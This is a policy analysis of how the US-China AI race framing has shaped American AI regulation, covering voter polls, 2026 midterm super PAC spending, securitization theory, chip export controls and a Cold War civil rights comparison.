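*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a question that Gallup worked on with SCSP, Eric Schmidt's think tank. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a poll that Fox News paid for. Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats, published its result in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants slower AI development, asked two such questions in one 2024 poll. Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* reports the first, and Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024) reports the second.

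| Pollster | Sample | Cautious option | Option for speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gallup and SCSP** | US adults, 2025 | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules | 80 percent to 9 |
| **Fox News** | 1,001 registered voters, December 12–15, 2025 | A careful approach, to manage potential risks | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 percent to 20 |
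| **Change Research** | 2,702 registered voters, April 3–7, 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US might cede its lead to China | Keeping the lead over stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| **AI Policy Institute** | Voters, late June 2024 | Use the American lead to set strict safety and testing rules | Move fast to outpace China | 50 percent to 23 |
| **AI Policy Institute** | Same poll | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move quickly to build the most powerful AI | 75 percent of each party chose caution |

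Gallup's result is hard to attribute to its sponsor's bias, since SCSP exists to help the United States win the technology contest. But the question's wording favors caution. Respondents were asked about *maintaining* rules, and many people would rather keep a protection than remove one. In 2025 the country had almost no binding safety rules for frontier developers, so respondents were partly defending rules that didn't exist. The question also didn't mention China. But in the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people who wanted the lead still put rules first.

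Fox did name China, but it contrasted "careful" with "rapid" without mentioning rules or saying that the country might lose its lead by being careful. Change Research stated that risk most plainly, and a majority still chose stricter rules. Republicans were the most reluctant, though more of them favored regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China down.

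Across the AI Policy Institute's two questions, support for caution was 25 points higher when the cautious option included keeping dangerous tools from foreign adversaries. That wording sets security against keeping the American lead in AI, so a voter who worries about China could choose caution because of that worry.

The institute polled on the subject again on June 10 and 11, 2026, surveying 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people volunteer to join. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78 percent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and 8 percent preferred no regulation. Few companies ask for no regulation at all, so the more useful result is that 65 percent wanted mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent wanted voluntary review, which Trump had ordered the week before.

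Support for mandatory safety testing before release was 72 percent in both parties. When the question was about federal *national-security* testing, support was 65 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among Democrats. The two questions differ in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that the national-security framing lowers support. Anthropic and several senators have presented safety testing as national security, apparently to win over Republicans. These figures don't suggest that Republican voters needed persuading, though Republican officials may have.

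### What happens after a warning about China

Nobody seems to have published a randomized experiment on how the China argument affects voters' views of AI regulation. Researchers usually measure a message's effect by showing it to one randomly chosen group but not another, then asking both the same question.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group founded by former House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same people about AI policy twice. At first, 66 percent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 percent preferred limits and 33 percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. The margin in favor of limits fell from 47 points to 17.

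That is a large effect, and the group recommended the message as a way to soften support for restrictions. But the poll had no control group, so some of the change may come from repeating the question right after a series of questions about the Chinese Communist Party, when people can guess which answer the pollster wants. The bias could also run the other way, since some people stick to their first answer to look consistent. Respondents heard only one side, and effects of this kind often shrink when people hear a reply and fade within weeks. The group was responding to Biden's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and AI has become much more familiar since then.

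Even so, this is the best evidence that the China argument can move opinion, and a reason not to rely too much on the 80 percent figures. The warning moved about one person in seven, though it didn't produce a majority for speed.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) randomly varied the features of hypothetical AI regulations in seven countries and measured which features people preferred. It did not test any argument about an AI race. It also asked whether AI requires regulation, and agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People in China may answer such questions cautiously, but the result doesn't support the idea that only Americans want rules.

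### The campaign groups

Both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main industry network, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the claim that regulation helps China among the network's core beliefs.

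Public First, the largest network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Anthropic barred the spending of its donations on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

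Gage reports that by November 6 the industry side had spent $27.9 million on candidates, and the safety and anti-industry groups had spent $44.4 million. The writer Molly White, who runs another tracker, puts the total at $79 million.

The leaders of Leading the Future cited competition with China to explain why they opposed Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. But at least some of the network's ads attacked his past job at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. Those ads were aimed at Democratic primary voters, who care less than Republicans about beating China, so they are weak evidence of what might work in a Republican district.

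Dan Cassino, who directs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the China message might help activate Republicans and make data centers easier to accept. He doubted it would outweigh electricity bills, because voters had mostly refused to accept higher energy prices in return for national security in the war with Iran. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried in January that talk of winning the race with China had become "commonplace".

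The two networks spent more than $21 million on the Bores race, their most expensive of the cycle. Bores, the industry's target, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

### What the November results can show

Leading the Future then put most of its money into safe seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that its groups spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". By Gage's count, the network lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. Its win rate elsewhere means little because, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, super PACs, especially those of the cryptocurrency industry, spread small sums among sure winners to look powerful.

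Public First had better results. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, those Republicans should have done better. The simpler explanation is that Democrats did well almost everywhere, gaining more than 40 House seats. This also accounts for much of the anti-industry groups' perfect record, since nine of the ten candidates they opposed were Republicans.

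*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in an October New York Times and Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Respondents to the first poll had to name one issue without a list, while those in the exit poll were asked specifically about AI and data centers, so the issue could matter to most voters even if it decided the vote of almost none.

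Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local contests. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, noted that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races had aired ads against technology companies or data centers.

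Voters gave their clearest verdict on AI in 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them. They were deciding about power prices, water and land, not safety rules for frontier models, but they rejected projects that politicians often defend as necessary to beat China.

### From polls to votes in Congress

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan, who is trying to pass her own bill, read the midterms as a demand for guardrails. A member of Congress could accept every poll described here and still vote against guardrails.

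The main reason is that few voters would punish a representative for siding with the industry. People who tell pollsters that AI rules are urgent but vote on prices or immigration put no pressure on that representative. Companies and their investors do notice even a single vote by a representative, and Leading the Future has more than $20 million left, which it says it will use in 2028. Hashim expects its losses to make lawmakers less afraid of it. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

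Voters also agree less on the specifics. When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress does. A legislator can therefore support "rules" in general and still oppose any given bill by objecting to who would enforce it or which state laws it would override.

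In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect this to divide the new majority, because the Democrats who won disagree about much else. Even a united party would need Republican help. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump would still have to sign any bill.

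## How the framing could crowd out oversight or motivate it

Most voters favored rules on AI throughout these years, so public opinion can't explain why some proposals took effect and others failed. Critics of the framing think it has crowded out oversight by preventing, weakening or delaying rules that the country would otherwise have adopted. Others think fear of China has led officials to control an industry they would have left alone.

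Both claims depend on what would have happened if nobody had described AI as a contest, which nobody can observe. But they predict different things. If the framing crowds out rules, officials should cite China when they drop one, and rules should get weaker after news that China is catching up. If it motivates rules, the strictest ones should deal with dangers that a rival could exploit, and they should attract politicians who usually oppose regulation. The framing could also have little effect, if politicians cite China to explain decisions they would have made anyway.

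### Securitization

The critics often rely on a theory from international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in 1998 that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this. Leaders can then take measures they could not otherwise justify, such as censoring newspapers in wartime. The theory explains how something becomes a security issue, whether or not the threat is real.

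In the AI debate, politicians and companies have presented both Chinese dominance and AI itself as threats to survival. The extraordinary measure against Chinese dominance is usually to set ordinary rules aside, while the measure against AI may be an emergency control. Securitization can therefore lead to more regulation or less, but either way it is likely to reduce debate, published evidence and chances to appeal.

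Two federal actions fit this description well. In December 2025 Trump moved against state AI laws by executive order, five months after 99 senators had voted to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a private letter to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But securitization failed with the moratorium. Senators heard the argument that state laws would help China win, and most treated it as one consideration among several.

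Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for signs of securitization in American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025 by mapping which words tend to appear close together. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the closest word to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". They concluded that American officials treat AI as a system whose risks they can manage.

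This is some evidence that the emergency talk did not completely take over American policy. But the study covers laws, orders and strategy documents, while politicians mostly talk about a race in speeches and hearings. Leach studied hearings and found the theme there, but couldn't show that it changed any senator's position.

### How a survival question narrows the choices

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025), Abiri similarly argues that once officials equate AI leadership with national security, a policy choice with several reasonable answers becomes a yes-or-no question about national survival, and leniency becomes "the only patriotic option".

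To write a law on model reviews, for example, Congress has to decide which models to cover, who tests them, how long the tests may take and what happens if a model fails. A legislator who wants a 20-day review of the five most powerful models is asking for much less than one who wants to license every model. If the only question is whether a rule helps America or China, both seem to be helping China.

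Abiri argues that sacrificing safety rules makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and racing ahead makes the country safer. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. But percentage gaps in performance are a poor guide to how long a lead lasts, and the average gap in time is about seven months on Epoch AI's index.

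Some of Abiri's examples also fit the opposite theory, that the framing motivates oversight. He quotes Amodei's 2023 warning to senators that pausing would hand power to adversaries, and says such talk encourages acceleration rather than regulation. But Amodei also asked for mandatory safety tests at the same hearing. Abiri also cites Chuck Schumer's warning that the Chinese Communist Party could set the rules for AI, which Schumer gave in a speech launching his own plan for AI legislation.

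The cancelled order of May 2026 only partly supports Abiri's argument. Trump first treated a voluntary review as a threat to the American lead, which is the yes-or-no thinking that Abiri describes. But twelve days later he signed nearly the same order with a shorter review, so he was willing to treat the review as a question of degree.

A clearer example comes from the military. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Scharre had warned of this danger in 2019. But Hegseth was deciding how the military would use AI, so his remark is weak evidence about rules for private developers.

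Law professors Arbel and Tokson make a more modest argument than Abiri. They accept that an American lead is worth having and that the government should protect it. But they object that officials weigh costs against benefits for medicines, cars and power plants, while talk of a race "short-circuits that analysis" for AI. They also think racing can help the rival catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

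This would not persuade someone who believes in the dominance doctrine, because a permanent advantage would outweigh almost any cost, even in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improving AI would probably run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, so rivals could catch up. They concede that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades. The argument therefore depends as much on a forecast about AI as on the language politicians use.

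### Who gains from the race story

In 2018, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave warned that talk of a race could start one. In passages from his 2025 *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who promote it gain investment, lighter rules or influence. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mostly among American companies.

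He and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that there were no signs of a huge Chinese state project to build AGI, and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close. Rendall and colleagues note that such a project has been proposed in the United States, where a congressional commission on China recommended developing AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

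The evidence on who gains is detailed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, gives several examples:

- In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Facebook was then in trouble over its handling of users' data.
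- In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI war".

Transformer's main funder also funded think tanks that helped shape Biden's chip controls, as the article discloses.

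These examples show that companies find the argument useful, but not that officials acted on it. One of the intelligence officials who looked into Altman's claim concluded it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Anthropic benefits when fear of China leads to limits on chip sales, while Nvidia benefits when the same fear leads officials to want the world to use American chips.

Supporters of the framing can reply that the rivalry is real regardless of who profits from describing it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call competition between the two countries "inevitable for now", but deny that the two are racing to AGI. Their denial covers only the Chinese government's present goals, and a private company could reach AGI without a state plan.

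But even if the rivalry is real, safety rules wouldn't necessarily make the United States lose it. That depends on how much time the rules take. The historian Niall Ferguson takes the contest seriously. In the summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), he describes one race between companies and another between two superpowers, and says that neither is meaningfully regulated. He presents this as a danger, so people can believe in the race without wanting fewer rules.

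### What the contest offers people who want rules

The framing could help safety regulation by drawing attention to it, by giving politicians cover, or by giving officials legal powers that already exist.

The simplest way the framing could motivate oversight is by drawing attention to AI. Congress has little time for technical subjects, but competition with China gets them onto the agenda. A House committee created to study the Chinese Communist Party spent part of its June 2025 hearing on whether AI systems might escape human control. However, the framing's effect is hard to separate from that of events. The heads of the big banks came to an urgent meeting about Mythos because the model could break into banks, and they would probably have come even if China had no AI industry.

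Political cover matters most to Republicans. A member who dislikes regulation can support safety rules as a way to keep the American lead without appearing to favor bigger government, as Romney did with his dominance bill and Obernolte with the FRONTIER Act. Neither bill has become law, so Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, went too far in telling Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The remark fits spending and trade restrictions better than duties on American companies.

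There is much better evidence that the security framing gives officials access to existing legal powers. The federal government has twice imposed binding requirements on frontier developers in the name of safety or security. Biden's reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, and the 2026 letter to Anthropic probably relied on the 2018 export control law. Congress wrote both laws with national defense in mind, and officials need a security reason to use them. Officials worried about discrimination or lost jobs have no comparable law for AI.

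Rules made under the same powers are fragile, because an administration can also end them on its own. The Trump administration ended both the reporting duties Biden imposed and the controls on Anthropic's models without a vote in Congress.

### Oversight of fewer dangers

The framing might also change which dangers the government oversees without changing how much oversight there is. Model theft, hacking and weapons are easier to present as threats from a foreign rival than biased hiring software, chatbots that harm children or domestic police surveillance are.

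Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 officials went from worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general to worrying about China in particular, and that the October 2022 chip controls followed. Congress took a similarly narrow approach to social media. In 2024 it passed a law to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, but it still hasn't passed a general privacy law that would also bind American companies.

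Trump's AI policy fits this pattern. Arbel and Tokson note that his 2025 Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from federal safety guidance. The plan also called for testing whether models could help with hacking or weapons. His June 2026 order further narrowed the focus to hacking.

Biden's documents fit the crowding-out argument less well. Guo and Zhang found that "privacy" and "right" were among the most connected words in their American texts, which include his 2023 order, and that "education", "employment" and "finance" were among the most influential. But a word's prominence in a document doesn't show that the document imposes duties related to it. The duties Biden's order put on developers concerned training, theft and dangerous abilities.

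Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* attributes the same imbalance to fear of future superintelligent systems, which it argues draws regulators' attention away from workers and people under surveillance today. This explanation doesn't depend on the contest with China, so a narrow rule is not by itself evidence that the democratic-versus-authoritarian framing narrowed it.

The narrowing has also happened mostly at the federal level. States have passed laws on deepfakes, children and hiring, and when Trump asked for a bill to override state AI laws, he exempted those on child safety. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm others, whether or not a foreign enemy is involved.

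### Chip controls as a test

Export controls on chips are the binding rules that the framing has most readily produced. Yet the policy kept changing, even under a president who talks constantly about winning, which suggests that fear of China is not enough to make officials adopt strict and stable rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's diffusion rule, saying it burdened industry and hurt diplomacy. In July the administration let sales of Nvidia's H20 resume, about a week before it published a plan called *Winning the Race*. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) described the anger of national security experts. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a share of the revenue.

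Biden's and Trump's advisers both wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about what winning meant. Several of Biden's advisers thought that AGI might come soon and that the first country to build it could gain a lasting advantage. On that view, every chip sold to China is a mistake. According to Transformer, some of Trump's advisers considered talk of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which would make selling chips the way to win.

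Gupta and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *The LLM Mirage*. They argue that officials limited computing power because they can count chips, license them and inspect shipments, but that officials never defined which uses of AI they wanted to prevent. As a result, they argue, nobody had to show that selling the H200 was safe, and the decision became a negotiation over business interests. They also argue that the controls miss many weapons. Ukraine's army, for example, uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia boards roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200.

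It is true that chip limits won't stop cheap drones, but officials had another danger in mind, and Mythos showed in 2026 that a general-purpose frontier model can be a serious hacking tool. A clearer definition might not have stopped the H200 decision, since the law gives the president wide discretion and the government stood to earn money from the sales.

Congress is now trying to reduce that discretion. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The administration could still allow H200 sales case by case.

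Jensen Huang had argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market at home, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia also promised to tighten checks on who uses its chips by requiring the smaller cloud companies that rent them out to verify customers' identities and locations. It made the promise the day before Huang's meetings with Congress began, when scandals over his conduct had increased scrutiny of the company in both parties (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). The scandals may have helped the bills as much as the framing did.

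The defense bill is a useful comparison because Congress passes one every year. In 2025 Republican leaders could not find the votes to add a ban on state AI laws to it. A year later, party leaders agreed to add limits on chip sales, while the bills on model safety will have to wait for a new Congress. Supporters of all these measures could appeal to fear of China, but the appeal helped most where the rule applied to trade with China and an agency already existed to enforce it.

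### Cold War civil rights

Foreign rivalry has affected American reform before. Legal historian Mary Dudziak described an earlier case, first in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988) and later in a book. The Soviet Union publicized American racism, and newly independent countries in Africa and Asia paid attention. American officials came to see civil rights reform as part of foreign policy.

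*Cold War Civil Rights* (Dudziak, 2025) begins with Jimmy Wilson, a Black handyman whom an Alabama court sentenced to death for a robbery of $1.95. Newspapers and governments around the world protested. Governor James Folsom received about a thousand letters a day, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sent him a telegram about the foreign reaction. After the state's highest court upheld the sentence, Folsom quickly granted clemency to end what he called the "international hullabaloo".

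The rivalry also limited reform. Anticommunism left little room for people who connected race with class or wanted broader social change. Because officials cared about America's image, a reform that looked good could be enough. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, that segregation hurt American prestige. Dudziak points out that the ruling helped the country's image whether or not schools then desegregated. In *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* (1997), she similarly concluded that a formal commitment to equality was enough to satisfy foreign critics, even though Little Rock, Arkansas, admitted only a token number of Black students to white schools.

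Opponents of civil rights also invoked the Cold War. In *Brown and Red*, Briker and Driver show that segregationists called integration a communist project to expand central government power and said it would create the discord Moscow wanted. Many segregationists believed this, so Briker and Driver warn against treating the argument as only a trick. The same caution applies to the argument that AI rules help China.

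This history resembles the AI debate in several ways. Both sides cited the same enemy to make their case, and the rivalry made some reforms easier while narrowing the debate. It is too early to tell whether the White House accord of September 2026 will turn out like token desegregation, with companies hiring auditors and announcing it but changing little about how they build models.

The likeness fails in important ways:

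- **Foreign critics.** The Soviet Union embarrassed the United States over segregation. China gains little from pointing out that American AI companies lack binding rules, and few foreign protesters demand them. The argument from values is therefore weaker now than it was in 1957.
- **The cost of reform.** Desegregating schools did not slow the building of missiles. Some AI rules could slow the technology that the two countries are competing over, so the argument from the lead is more plausible than the segregationists' version of it.
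- **A movement.** Civil rights protesters kept creating crises that officials had to answer, and they could claim rights under the Constitution. AI safety has wide support in polls but no mass movement, and nobody has a constitutional right to a tested model.

Dudziak also had better evidence than anyone has about AI. In Wilson's case, she could trace the foreign protests to Dulles, then to Folsom, and finally to a decision that Folsom explained himself.

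### The cases compared

For each main case from 2023 to 2026, the table gives the argument people made about China or the contest, the rule that resulted, and other explanations for the result.

| Case | Argument used | Resulting rule | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–24** | Lead, security and values | None | Divided Congress; supporters disagreed on the form of regulation |
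| **Biden's order, October 2023** | Mostly safety, with some security and values | Reports to the government on training and tests | Alarm over ChatGPT; companies had already made similar promises |
| **California's SB 1047, 2024** | Lead (opponents); security (supporters) | None, after a veto | Industry lobbying; Newsom's objection to size limits |
| **Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025** | Lead | Reporting duties ended | Change of party; campaign promise |
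| **Ten-year moratorium on state laws, 2025** | Lead | None; states kept their laws | Child safety; musicians; states' powers |
| **California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025** | Little from supporters; lead from RAISE's opponents | Safety plans and incident reports | Democratic control of both states; lobbying that weakened RAISE |
| **Trump's order on state laws, December 2025** | Lead | Lawsuits and threats to funding | Industry lobbying; dislike of anti-discrimination rules |
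| **Trump's order on model reviews, June 2026** | Security, with lead used to shorten the review | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Mythos; Trump's dislike of regulation |
| **Letter to Anthropic, June 2026** | Security | Two models withdrawn for 18 days | Pentagon dispute; an export law already in place |
| **White House accord, September 2026** | Little about China | Voluntary audits and controls | Break-in at Hugging Face; public concern |
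| **Federal safety bills, 2026** | Leadership and public safety | None yet | Break-ins; midterm elections; disagreement over state laws |
| **Chip export controls, 2025–26** | Security for limits; lead for sales | Limits loosened in 2025; Congress close to tightening them | Nvidia's sales; government revenue; scandals |

The argument that rules threaten America's lead over China appears in most cases where officials removed or weakened a rule. This would happen if the framing crowded out oversight, but also if Republicans and technology companies opposed rules for other reasons and chose the most popular argument available. The moratorium is the best evidence against a strong effect, since it failed even though Republicans controlled the Senate, companies wanted it and its supporters cited China.

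Counting cases like these can mislead even with a longer table. Suppose lobbyists cite China against the five strictest of ten state bills, and four of those fail, while only one of the five milder bills fails. Citing China would seem to raise the failure rate from 20 percent to 80 percent, but the bills' strictness alone could explain the whole difference.

A sound test would compare bills of similar strictness, record what people said about China before each bill's outcome was known, and include proposals that sponsors dropped before introducing them. It would also need a change in the strength of the China argument that was unrelated to anything else affecting a bill's chances. The release of DeepSeek's R1 might have provided one, because it surprised American politicians, but it came on the day Trump took office, so nobody can separate its effect in Washington from that of the new administration.

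State legislation offers a better test. A researcher could compare bills on frontier models with bills on deepfakes or children's chatbots, before and after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. If the China argument crowds out rules, the frontier bills should do worse after the release, while the others change little. The result would be imprecise because only a handful of states have considered serious frontier bills. A randomized experiment could add evidence by giving legislators' staff a bill summary, with a warning about China in half the copies.

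To study a single decision, such as Trump's cancellation of the May 2026 order, researchers need the kind of evidence Dudziak had, including drafts, messages and notes of phone calls. The public can request a president's records from five years after the president leaves office, but a president can restrict some categories for up to twelve years. If Trump serves out his term, requests could begin in January 2034.
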